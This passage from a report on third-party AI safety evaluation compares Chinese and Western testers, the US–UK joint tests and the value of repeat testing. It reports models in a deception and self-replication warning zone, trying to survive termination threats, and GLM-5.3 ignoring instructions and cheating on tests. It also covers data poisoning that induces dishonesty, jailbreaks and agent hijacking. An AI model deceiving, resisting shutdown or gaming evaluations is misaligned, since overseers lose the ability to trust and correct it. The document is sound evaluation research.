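Losing access to a model can also prevent evaluators from redoing old results. When METR updated its method for estimating time horizons, it re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models it had estimates for, partly because some were no longer publicly available. A developer that retires a model can therefore make a comparison impossible to repeat, even if it isn't trying to hide anything.

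Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that evaluators face short testing windows, limited access and expensive benchmarks because companies let them in voluntarily. "As a result, you have to stay on their good side," he said. He is probably right about time and access, which a company can extend whenever it likes. But even if the law guaranteed access to every model, someone would still have to pay experts for thousands of hours of baselines.

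Relying on developers' goodwill could affect what evaluators say as well as what they test. METR tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in 2025 under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve its post about the test. METR disclosed this at the top of the post. An evaluator with a weaker reputation, or fewer other companies to work with, might find it harder to insist on such a notice.

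Brundage and colleagues also warn about legal liability. Evaluators have far less money than developers, and a lawsuit over a model they had assessed could cost many times their fee. Some may reasonably turn down the riskiest systems, where an independent assessment would be most useful. If a domain has only one specialist and it refuses, no other specialist can do the assessment.

### Specialists or many broader evaluators

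Specialists can test in more depth because they have access and expertise that others lack. Volunteers with ordinary accounts could not have tested Anthropic's internal monitors, and few people outside SecureBio have both an unprotected version of a frontier model and the knowledge to recognise a dangerous answer. Specialists also make it possible to compare companies. METR used the same process for four developers in its Frontier Risk Report, and Brundage and colleagues argue that evaluators who work with several companies can notice patterns and pass on good practices that each company would miss on its own.

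When an evaluator uses the same test everywhere, it also repeats any mistakes in that test. The scores are still comparable, so they may look more trustworthy than they are.

In the California report, Bommasani and colleagues argue for breadth based on the scale, diversity and independence of outside testers. They value diversity partly because developers' staff often have little in common with the people AI is most likely to harm.

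Having many testers helps most clearly with safeguards. A single way through a filter is enough to show that it is weak, and each additional attacker makes finding one more likely. The finding may also help other companies, because a trick that works on one model often works on others. Bommasani and colleagues note that this requires a way to pass findings on to everyone affected, which mostly doesn't exist yet.

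Having diverse evaluators matters most for finding problems nobody has decided to look for. A specialist in deception will probably not notice that a chatbot gives bad advice to farmers or mishandles a regional dialect, but people who use it for farming advice or in that dialect might notice within a day. They need permission to test the product and publish what they find, but not secret access.

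Having many people try different tasks is much less useful for measuring a trend. A thousand people would discover many things Mythos 5.2 can do, but it would be hard to tell from their results how much better it is than the previous model. METR judged it a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, mainly because of its performance on the contest to train a small language model quickly. METR could make that judgement because earlier models had been given the same task. Opening biology tests to large numbers of volunteers would also spread the dangerous knowledge that the tests are meant to keep contained.

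It is harder to say whether METR or a volunteer is more independent. METR takes no payment from developers but works under agreements with them, so much of its most valuable work does not count as third-party evaluation under the strict California definition. A volunteer has no such agreement to lose, but the company can close the volunteer's account.

The two approaches can be combined, as Gray Swan does when it organises large numbers of attackers around a fixed set of targets. Brundage and colleagues suggest assembling teams from large general firms, specialist evaluators and individual experts, and training academics to do some of the work. Universities have many people with suitable technical skills, some of whom would welcome the extra income. Several of the paper's contributors work at METR or Apollo Research, which could expect more work if companies adopted its ideas, but the paper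 acknowledges the drawbacks. A team drawn from several organisations may struggle to keep its standards consistent, and when it misses something, each member can assume the fault was in someone else's part of the work.

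## Which risks Chinese evaluators test, and how this compares with Western coverage

The best documented Chinese evaluators look for many of the same dangers as METR, Apollo Research and the Western institutes. Before Chinese companies offer a chatbot to the public, they must also test it and show the authorities that it avoids illegal and politically forbidden content. The US, the UK and the EU have no close equivalent to this requirement.

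### Who tests in China

In China, several organisations share the work that a single body, UK AISI, does in the UK. Some of them write standards rather than run tests.

| Body | Public or private | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | Public research institute | Tests Chinese and American models for severe risks |
| Concordia AI | Private social enterprise | Monitors models from 15 developers and writes risk frameworks |
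| China AI Safety and Development Association | Mixed: an association of universities, state institutes and other bodies | Represents Chinese AI safety work abroad |
| Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance | Public, working with the Chinese Academy of Sciences | Builds safety benchmarks |
| TC260 and CNCERT-CC | State bodies under the internet regulator | Write standards and guidance |
| Z.ai, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and other developers | Private companies | Test their own models |

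The association is China's closest equivalent to a national institute in dealings with foreign governments. It appeared in Paris in February 2025, but its members mostly publish tests under their own names, so it adds little coverage itself. The Beijing institute's main recent contribution is a benchmark, presented in *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026).

Two bodies within the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the main internet regulator, released the AI Safety Governance Framework. TC260 drafts many of China's technical AI standards, and CNCERT-CC is the country's computer emergency centre. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that many of the country's leading experts and laboratories also contributed. The first version came out in September 2024, and Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* describes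 it as a toolbox rather than a new law. According to Lin's *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management* (2025), the government drafted the second version with research organisations and leading companies and released it a year later.

Developers sometimes bring in outsiders. *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026) reports that Z.ai worked on GLM-5.3 with Tsinghua and Nankai universities and with security firms including Qi An Xin and Tencent's Xuanwu Lab. They used the model to find 2,436 verified flaws in 269 software projects. This work, which the report calls red-teaming, mainly measured how well the model finds weaknesses in other people's software and doesn't show whether the model's own protections would stop an attacker.

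### Shanghai AI Laboratory's tests

Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) covers seven risks: hacking, biological and chemical dangers, persuasion, deception, uncontrolled AI research, self-replication, and collusion between AI agents. For each, the lab considers where people will use the model, who or what could cause harm, and which model abilities would make that harm possible.

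The laboratory then places models in green, yellow or red zones. A red line marks an unacceptable outcome, and a yellow line is an early warning that calls for stronger safety measures. In July 2025, no model had crossed a red line. None had crossed the yellow line for hacking or uncontrolled AI research, but some reasoning models were in the yellow zone for self-replication or deception. These ratings predate the large jump in hacking ability that UK AISI saw in April 2026, so they are a poor guide to current models.

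Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) updated the report in February under the same title. They list 13 models, eight Chinese and five American, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Kimi K2 and GLM-4.7. None is from DeepSeek or from the Intern series, which the laboratory trains itself. The update covers five of the seven risks.

| Risk | What the laboratory added or changed | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking | 17 complex scenarios, in a benchmark that now has 32 simulated environments | On separate hacking puzzles, models solved easy and medium ones quickly but failed those that needed long planning |
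| Persuasion | Tests of how far newly released models can shift other models' opinions | Recent reasoning models were much more persuasive than earlier ones. A new training method cut the shifts by up to 62% |
| Deception | Training on small amounts of bad data | Corrupting 1–5% of the data was enough to make a model dishonest in unrelated areas |
| Uncontrolled AI research | Agents that expand their own memory and tools | Reminding agents to be safe gave only superficial protection |
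| Self-replication | Copying under limited resources and repeated threats of termination | The tests identified dangerous ways for models to spread or try to survive |

The laboratory did not rerun its biology, chemistry or collusion tests for this update. The report's overview includes all seven risks, so a reader could easily assume that the 13 models were tested for each one.

### Concordia AI's monitoring and frameworks

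Concordia AI runs a monitoring platform that tracks models from 15 developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. It covers hacking, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control, according to *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, which introduced the platform's first report, for the third quarter of 2025. Concordia built it because developers' self-assessments are not standardised and one-off outside tests can't show how risks change over time, and regular monitoring could fix both problems. The four domains do not include persuasion, which Shanghai AI Laboratory tests.

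Concordia and the laboratory wrote the second version of the laboratory's risk framework together, so their judgements are not fully independent. The framework sets red lines for hacking, biological risks, chemical risks, large-scale persuasion and loss of control. The four risks in the EU's Code of Practice are almost the same, but they also cover nuclear and radiological weapons.

In November 2026 Concordia published a companion framework with Z.ai for open-weight models, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026). It recommends that a developer test both the model it plans to release and what a skilled attacker could turn that model into. The developer would retrain the model for harmful work, such as hacking, and then measure its abilities. The framework also suggests treating an open-weight model as dangerous at a lower level of ability than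 a closed one, because nobody can monitor its users or withdraw it after release.

The framework's list of risks leaves out loss of control. Tse and colleagues say there is no substantial evidence that open release makes this risk worse than closed release does. This is hard to reconcile with their emphasis on irreversibility. A developer can switch off a closed model that starts behaving dangerously, but nobody can switch off every downloaded copy of an open one. Tse and colleagues say they will add loss of control if the evidence changes.

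Working with Z.ai gives Concordia a better chance of influencing a leading developer, but it also means Concordia has a relationship to protect if its monitoring produces a bad result for Z.ai. METR and SecureBio face the same problem with American companies.

### The compulsory tests of content

China's 2023 rules on generative AI require a security assessment and registration with the authorities for public services that could influence opinion or mobilise people. In 2024 TC260's *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service* turned these duties into a detailed test. A national standard replaced that document in November 2025.

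The 2024 document lists 31 risks. They include threats to state power and "core socialist values", but also discrimination, breaches of privacy and the theft of business secrets. A company must have at least 2,000 test questions. Its model must refuse at least 95% of the questions in a set that it should not answer, and no more than 5% of those in a set that it should answer. The 5% limit stops a company from passing with a chatbot that refuses every question about politics.

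A Chinese developer can run the tests for forbidden content itself or hire someone else, and officials can also question the model before they let the service launch. A company that fails can lose its market. The frameworks from Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia carry no such penalty, so a developer with a small safety team will probably test for forbidden content before biological weapons risks. Z.ai did not report results for hacking, agent security or safeguards when it released GLM-5.2. This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, since Z.ai might have run those tests privately or considered them bad publicity.

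Western governments pay less attention to much of this content. Neither the UK institute nor CAISI has instructions to test for bias, and discrimination is not among the four main risks in the EU's Code. The Chinese rules therefore require more specific testing for discrimination by chatbots than the Western arrangements for advanced models do.

Chinese and Western evaluators disagree about what counts as a good result on political content. CAISI's 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek's models listed censorship as a possible risk to users and to American national security, so a refusal that helps a model pass in China can count against it in the United States.

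### Chinese and Western coverage by domain

The table compares published tests and legal requirements. It includes the international network's joint exercises only for fraud by agents, where they are the clearest Western example.

| Domain | China | United States, United Kingdom and EU |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking | Shanghai AI Laboratory, Concordia, developers | Developers, CAISSI, UK AISI, Irregular |
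| Biological and chemical weapons | Shanghai AI Laboratory in 2025, Concordia | Developers, UK AISI, SecureBio |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | No confirmed test | A US taskforce covers them; the EU's Code requires developers to assess them |
| Persuasion | Shanghai AI Laboratory, using models as targets | UK AISI, using people; Anthropic, using simulated targets |
| Deception | Shanghai AI Laboratory | Developers, Apollo Research, UK AISI |
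| AI research | Shanghai AI Laboratory, on agents that change themselves | METR and developers, on how well models do research |
| Self-replication | Shanghai AI Laboratory | UK AISI |
| Fraud by AI agents | Shanghai AI Laboratory in 2025, on groups of agents | Joint exercise on individual agents |
| Forbidden content | Compulsory for public services | Mostly left to developers |

Chinese and Western evaluators' lists of risk domains are more alike than their tests. METR tests whether AI could speed up the development of more powerful AI. In its update, Shanghai AI Laboratory tests whether an agent develops unsafe behavior as it stores memories and builds tools. A model too weak to contribute to AI research could still fail the Shanghai test, for instance by reusing an unsafe tool it had written earlier.

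Persuasion testing has a similar problem. UK AISI studied persuasion in people, while the Shanghai update measured how far one model could shift another's stated opinions. Testing on models is cheap enough to repeat with every release, but it may miss what changes people's minds. A model might also change its answer in response to an argument that wouldn't persuade most people.

### Untested risks and unpublished results

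An empty cell in the Chinese column can mean that nobody ran a test or that nobody published one. Content testing is the clearest case of mostly unpublished work. The law requires an assessment for a large public chatbot, but the public usually sees neither the questions nor the scores.

Shanghai AI Laboratory described its biology tests, but its February update has no biology results. The laboratory marked the parts of the report that it had updated, and biology was not among them. This is good evidence that it didn't run those tests for this report, though another Chinese body could have tested the same models.

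Tse and colleagues write that Z.ai first gave GLM-5.3 to vetted security partners, then widened access, and released the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. The count of software flaws is public, but readers can't tell from it what result would have made Z.ai keep the weights private.

There is no good evidence on whether Chinese evaluators test models for nuclear weapons risks. Chinese weapons laboratories could be testing models in secret, as the American taskforce can. The NSA also has a secret hacking benchmark, so foreign readers can't be sure what American tests cover either.

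### What the American government tests on Chinese models

In April, CAISI (2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in five areas: hacking, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. Only hacking is a risk domain. The tests in the other four areas measure general ability, which matters for economic competition and may indicate future risks.

CAISI concluded that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the best American models. It used results from many models to estimate an ability score for each model and a difficulty score for each task. Under this method, a model has a 50% chance of completing a task when the two scores are equal, and a higher chance when its ability score is greater. CAISI then checked when American models had reached DeepSeek's ability score.

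All five areas had equal weight, so hacking contributed a fifth of the overall score. A model that is eight months behind overall could be much closer in hacking, or further behind. On CAISI's set of hard hacking puzzles, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored an estimated 32%, against 46% for Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and 71% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

DeepSeek's own results put the model only about two months behind. CAISI had committed to its tests in advance and included some that weren't public, so it had less room to choose flattering ones. An outside test like this can add useful evidence even when the developer has already published scores.

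CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from July, went further into risk. It put the model's hacking ability at about the level of Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. It also tested protections in three ways:

- **Hacking requests:** GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious requests, even with a public jailbreak. But it never refused to help in ten tasks that involved building a working attack on software without an openly malicious purpose.
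- **Biology questions:** it answered sensitive questions more often than the American models tested, though less often than other Chinese ones.
- **Agent hijacking:** none of the public attacks took control of the model through hidden instructions in emails, calendars or documents. Attacks that CAISI developed against each model took more attempts to work on GLM-5.2 than on other open-weight models.

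The biology test measured whether the model answered and how much detail it gave, but not whether the details were correct. A model that gave detailed but useless instructions could therefore look more dangerous than one that gave a short, accurate answer. CAISI also ran general science tests that include biology, but these don't measure how much GLM-5.2 would help someone make a weapon.

CAISI tested the model without removing its refusals, which a determined person could do, so the results are a lower bound on what such a person could get from it. CAISI's mandate also includes searching foreign models for backdoors, but the assessment reports no such test.

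### UK AISI's comparison of open and closed models

UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that defenders have four to seven months before the hacking abilities of the best closed models become available to everyone through open-weight models, down from six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025.

The institute gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, which covered four levels of difficulty. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4 Pro matched one from five months earlier. The institute also tested whether the models could plan and carry out long attacks in simulated networks. The attack in one network required 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older, while DeepSeek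 V4 Pro did worse than the older Claude Sonnet 4.5.

UK AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than short tasks. The networks also lack active defenders, so success in them doesn't mean a model could break into a well-protected company.

Price may matter as much as the gap. A full run on the network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek for the cost of one with Opus. The extra attempts could help a lot with attacks that sometimes work by luck, but they would not help if DeepSeek always got stuck at the same step.

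The gap may not keep shrinking. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry's analysis for Epoch AI, compares the newer GLM-5.3 with closed models and finds a gap of six to seven months. Epoch AI uses a different index, so the two figures don't show that the gap has grown. Both analyses cover only hacking, and UK AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities.

### Whether anyone tests these models for the remaining risks

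Several evaluators tested GLM-5.3 in the three months after its release. CAISI published an assessment of the model's hacking ability on September 17. On October 30, Japan's AI safety institute reported that the model's ability to develop attack code was more than double its predecessor's, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

Anthropic also tested GLM-5.3. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to get past the model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic competes with GLM's developer, Z.ai, and benefits from the comparison, but CAISI's finding that GLM-5.2 never refused to build attacks makes the result easier to believe.

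*Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that Irregular found GLM-5.3 could complete 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model. In separate tests, the model repeatedly ignored instructions. Pogorelec (2026) describes the same tests in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*. The results are evidence of both what the model can do and what it tends to do, a combination that government studies of Chinese models mostly lack.

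The next table shows confirmed outside tests of three recent models. UK AISI and CAISI (2026) jointly ran a hacking test on a fourth, Moonshot's Kimi K3.

| Model | Hacking | Biology | Other risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI, UK AISI | – | – |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, UK AISI | CAISI, refusals only | Agent hijacking: CAISI |
| GLM-5.3 | CAISI, Japan's institute, Irregular, Anthropic | – | Ignoring instructions: Irregular |

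None of these three models has a confirmed test for persuasion, self-replication or automated AI research. Shanghai AI Laboratory has tests for all three risks, but its February update covered models available by the end of January, before any of these models came out. Evaluators can use its GLM-4.7 results to decide what to look for in GLM-5.3, but the newer model still needs its own test. UK AISI could also run its self-replication tests on the downloaded weights, so lack of access doesn't explain why there are no confirmed results.

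Hacking may get most of the attention because the danger is immediate and a test has a clear result, since the model either breaks into the simulated system or doesn't. It is also the first domain named in CAISI's mandate. Deception test results need more interpretation, and persuasion studies are convincing only with human participants. These are reasons to test hacking first, but they don't reduce the other risks of an open model.

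### Contact between Chinese and Western evaluators

Chinese and American evaluators can test models from each other's countries without talking to each other. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 from a public website and ran it on rented servers, and Shanghai AI Laboratory tested American models that were already on the market. Both have also used Cybench, a public set of hacking challenges. Using the same test makes some results easier to compare, but both evaluators can then miss the same risks.

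China is not a member of the international network, so most confirmed direct contact is through experts and private organisations. Concordia AI and FAR.AI, the American safeguard-testing nonprofit, held a workshop on open-weight models at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in 2026. Concordia held another workshop in Paris that year. The Western researcher Stephen Casper also commented on Concordia's joint framework with Z.ai.

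Some of the same people also work together on research priorities. The steering committee of *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) includes Concordia's Brian Tse and Tsinghua University's Xue Lan, alongside Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum. Meserole links the committee's Chinese experts to the leading American developers.

These meetings can help evaluators agree on what to measure and how. They are much less demanding than a joint test, in which both sides would have to share questions, run the same model and explain any difference in their scores. The South Korean and Singaporean institutes ran a joint test for data leaks, but there is no confirmed case of a Chinese and a Western evaluator running one for a severe risk. Open-weight models would be the easiest to start with, since neither side would need to give the other access to an unreleased system.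 Hacking and biology tests would still be awkward to share, because a good set of questions can reveal what the evaluator who wrote it knows about making an attack work.

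## Where evaluators test the same domains

No joint test for a severe risk by Chinese and Western evaluators has been confirmed, but the American and British institutes have run several. In April 2024 they signed an agreement to test advanced models together and share research and model access, according to UK AISI's announcement. Their joint work can show what a second evaluator adds in a domain that another already covers.

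### The joint tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 in 2024

In late 2024, UK AISI and the American centre, then called the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI), tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. Each institute ran its own tests and compared each model with several similar ones. Both models are now far out of date, so the scores are useful only as a record of how the two institutes' work overlapped.

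The table's results come from US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* and *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*. Each pair of percentages lists the new model's score first and the best comparison model's score second.

| Domain | Institute | Test | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | US | 40 public challenges | 32.5% v 35% | 45% v 35% |
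| | UK | Apprentice-level tasks, from a set of 47 | 36% v 29% | 36% v 46% |
| Biology | US | Public multiple-choice questions | Similar to other models | Similar to other models |
| | UK | Not published | – | – |
| Software and AI development | US | Improving machine-learning models | 57% v 48% | 48% v 49% |
| | UK | Software engineering | 66% v 64% | 50% v 67% |
| | UK | General reasoning | 47% v 35% | 57% v 58% |
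| Safeguards | US | Public jailbreaks | Mostly got past them | Not tested |
| | UK | Public and private jailbreaks | Routinely got past them | Not tested |

For hacking, both institutes used "capture the flag" challenges, in which a model has to break into a practice system and find a hidden string of text. The American challenges came from Cybench, a public benchmark that CAISSI and Shanghai AI Laboratory have since used. UK AISI used 15 public challenges and 32 private ones. Each model got ten attempts at each challenge and passed if it succeeded at least once.

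The second hacking test of Claude used different tasks and supported the same conclusion, that the model was about as good as its rivals. Claude scored slightly below the best comparison model in the American test and slightly above it in the British one, where the gap was one task out of 14.

The British tasks also helped to check whether the model had memorised answers to the American ones, which were public and may have been in its training data. In their technical report on Claude, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) note that the model did slightly worse on the private British tasks than on the public ones, which could be a sign of memorisation. The sample was too small to be sure, but the results gave some evidence that the main conclusions did not depend on memorised answers.

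UK AISI also had experts help Claude when it got stuck. On one hard task, which automatic scoring would have recorded only as a failure, the model consistently found two of three weaknesses in a system but could not exploit the most important one, even with hints.

In the American hacking test, o1 scored ten points above the best comparison model, but in the British test it scored ten points below the best one. The British figure is based on 13 tasks, so ten points is roughly one task. In the technical report on o1, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) treat its British results in finding and exploiting weaknesses as within the margin of error. The report gives o1's apprentice-level score as 46% in the opening summary but 36% in the detailed results.

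The comparison model that beat o1 in the British test was the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which scored 46%. A month earlier, UK AISI had reported a score of 36% for the same model at the same level. That 10-point difference is as large as the gap between Sonnet and o1 in the later test.

o1's lead in the American tests was also uncertain, because each score had a standard error of about eight points. More convincingly, o1 solved every challenge that any comparison model solved, plus three in cryptography that none of them solved. It solved one of those three in all ten attempts, another in three of the ten, and the last in one.

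The institutes concluded that o1 was largely on a par with the other models, except for its additional ability in cryptography, which showed up in the American test. UK AISI sorted its tasks by nine skills, none of which was cryptography, so such an improvement could easily have gone unnoticed in its scores. The British result made it harder to interpret o1's lead in the American test as a general jump in hacking ability. Having a second test with different tasks therefore changed the conclusion modestly.

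Both institutes tested software and AI development, but they measured different skills. US AISI asked models to improve the quality or speed of a machine-learning model, while UK AISI set general software tasks. On the US tasks, o1 was level with the best comparison model, and on the UK tasks it was 17 points behind. Both results can be right, because a model can be good at tuning another model and worse at ordinary programming.

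The safeguard tests overlapped the most. US AISI got past Claude's protections in most cases with publicly available jailbreaks. UK AISI reached the same conclusion using both public and private jailbreaks, though the private ones mattered less because the public ones already worked.

In biology, US AISI found that Claude performed well below human experts on most sets of questions, but slightly above them on questions about DNA and protein sequences when it could use specialist software. UK AISI did not publish its biology findings, so readers cannot tell whether the second test replicated the first.

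Even the tests that used different tasks were not fully independent. Both institutes ran the models in the same kind of simple loop, in which a model takes one step, sees the result and chooses the next. They also tested the same pre-release version of o1, which had trouble using tools and formatting its answers. Both adapted their software to reduce these problems, but any that remained could have lowered both sets of scores.

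Like the two institutes, METR assessed the upgraded Claude, according to Anthropic's *Claude 3 Model Card October Addendum*. OpenAI mentioned the institutes' tests in its o1 system card but left out the results, so anyone relying on the card would have missed the disagreement about hacking.

### The joint test of Kimi K3

In July 2026 the same two institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, tested the hacking ability of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. They published their assessment a week after the model came out and four days before the deadline Moonshot had set for releasing the model's weights. This time they presented a single set of results and did not specify which institute had run which test.

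They used two main tests. The first, ExploitBench, is a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University with 41 tasks based on recent flaws in the software that runs web code in the Chrome browser. It measures how far a model gets in turning a known flaw into a working attack. The second, The Last Ones, is the 32-step simulated attack on a company network that UK AISI built and had already used on GLM-5.2.

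| Result | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Most capable US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 24% | Significantly higher |
| ExploitBench tasks in which the model could run any code it chose | 0 of 41 | – | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached in The Last Ones | 17 | 11 | 28.5 |
| Complete attacks in The Last Ones | 1 of 10 | – | 6 or 7 of 10 |

The two tests used different tasks and produced the same ranking, which makes it more credible that Kimi K3 was better than GLM-5.2 and well behind the leading American models. But the agreement was between methods rather than institutes, since there was no earlier result for a second evaluator to confirm or overturn. Readers also can't see whether the American and British staff disagreed about anything, as they could with o1.

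Pooling the work was probably sensible, because Moonshot's hosting of the model limited the institutes to a selection of their hacking tests, and testing separately would have taken longer. But it also meant that both institutes relied on the same evidence. They estimated Kimi K3's overall hacking ability from ExploitBench alone, so any fault in that benchmark would have affected their shared conclusion.

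The Last Ones has no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI warned in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (April 2026) that undefended networks would soon be so easy that they would no longer distinguish between the strongest models.

### UK AISI's test of GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra

UK AISI then built harder networks in consultation with the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls and no planted way in, so a model has to find a route the designers did not intend. The institute published the first results on December 1, 2026, in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*.

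GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the network in all 12 attempts. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 attempts, and an unrelated technical fault stopped its twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). Thesis9 adds that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start.

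OpenAI had already reached a similar view of these models. In August OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra, which it had not yet released, had reached its "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. A model can reach this threshold in either of two ways:

- It finds previously unknown flaws in many well-protected, critical real-world systems and builds working attacks on them, without human help.
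- It plans and carries out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets from start to finish, given only a general goal.

OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra Critical and reported a perfect score on ExploitBench when it released the model in September, according to Gooding's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. When OpenAI rebuilt ExploitBench using flaws from the previous three months, the score fell to 39.0%. The model scored 42.4% on another benchmark, ExploitGym, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*.

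UK AISI's test did not change OpenAI's conclusion, because both models already had the Critical rating, but it added evidence that a higher score on OpenAI's benchmark could not have provided. That benchmark, ExploitBench, measures whether a model can build an attack on a known flaw, which is closer to the first part of OpenAI's definition. UK AISI's test, Zero Energy, measures whether a model can find its way through a whole company network on its own, which is closer to the second part.

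Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that, after the test, the National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their resilience.

The security company Irregular was a third evaluator. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes tests on real software and devices, again with no planted flaws. GPT-6 Astra completed 86 of 226 challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol completed 34, but neither completed any in the hardest group. Irregular concluded that GPT-6 Astra's abilities did not extend to fully hardened targets.

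This conflicts less with the Zero Energy result than it seems to. Zero Energy is better protected than UK AISI's earlier networks, but it is still a simulation without defenders. Someone who saw only the perfect score might think the model could break into anything, while someone who saw only the results from Irregular's hardest group might underestimate the danger to an ordinary company. The perfect scores also can't show whether GPT-6.2 Astra is better than GPT-6 Astra, so evaluators still need harder benchmarks to measure progress.

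OpenAI tested the protections against hacking separately. It reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of hacking jailbreaks, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. UK AISI had switched these protections off for its own test, so its results can't be used to check that figure.

### When a second test is worth more than a first

Even a useful second test can be the wrong choice if the evaluators could instead have tested something nobody had examined.

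Suppose a model has a danger in some domain, and one test has a 0.7 chance of finding it and a 0.3 chance of missing it. A second, fully independent test of the same quality would raise the chance that at least one test finds the danger by 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, from 0.7 to 0.91. In a domain that nobody has tested, a first test of that quality would raise the chance from zero to 0.7.

Two tests with similar methods tend to miss the same problems. If the first test misses 30% of problems and the second finds only a fifth of those, the second test adds 6 percentage points to the share found (0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06).

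Domains also differ in importance. Here, a domain's importance means the chance that the model has a danger of that kind, multiplied by the harm that people could prevent if they knew about it. The value of a test is the domain's importance multiplied by the gain in the chance of finding the danger. For the second test to be the better choice, the following must hold:

importance of the tested domain × gain from the second test > importance of the untested domain × 0.7

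Dividing 0.7 by the gain gives the number of times more important the tested domain must be.

| Share of missed dangers that the second test finds | Chance that either test finds the danger | Gain | Times more important the tested domain must be |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1.00 | 0.30 | 2.3 |
| 70% (independent) | 0.91 | 0.21 | 3.3 |
| 20% (similar methods) | 0.76 | 0.06 | 11.7 |

Suppose that hacking is tested, persuasion is not, and hacking is five times as important. An independent second test of hacking is worth 5 × 0.21 = 1.05, more than the 0.7 for a first test of persuasion. A second hacking test with similar methods is worth 5 × 0.06 = 0.30, so the persuasion test would be better. The choice depends on how much the second test's methods differ from the first's, as well as on how important hacking is.

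The calculation relies on several assumptions:

- Both options cost the same, and the same evaluators could do either.
- A first test in the new domain would be as good as the first test in the old one.
- The first test in the old domain definitely takes place.
- Tests never report a danger that isn't there.
- The only benefit of a test is finding a danger.

Assuming that all tests are equally good favours the untested domain. Evaluators have had years to improve their hacking tests, and a first test in a new domain may be much weaker. If the new test had only a 0.3 chance of finding a danger, hacking would need to be only 1.4 times as important as the new domain to justify a second, independent hacking test. Skills also limit the choice, because a hacking specialist who drops a test can't simply run a persuasion study with thousands of participants.

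The assumption about false alarms is fairly reasonable for capability tests. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) argues that a success proves the model has at least that much ability, while a failure proves much less. But a success is weaker evidence if the model took a shortcut, and in July 2026 UK AISI reported finding cheating in all of its hacking evaluations. A second test is more useful when the first may have overstated a danger, because it can then correct overestimates as well as underestimates.

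Nobody knows the true probabilities for the tests of o1, Kimi K3 or the Astra models. Measuring how much two tests overlap would require a list of the dangers each missed. The best available clue is how their tasks differ, which suggests that Zero Energy added more to OpenAI's exploit benchmarks than the private jailbreaks added to the public ones in 2024.

### Why several evaluators test hacking and biology

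Evaluators broadly agree that hacking and biological weapons are serious threats. In an early account of its work, UK AISI listed cyberattacks and chemical and biological misuse first among the abilities that would concern it most. Governments already employed experts on hacking and biological weapons. Staff from the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA helped US AISI with its hacking tests of o1, and staff from the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security helped with the biology tests.

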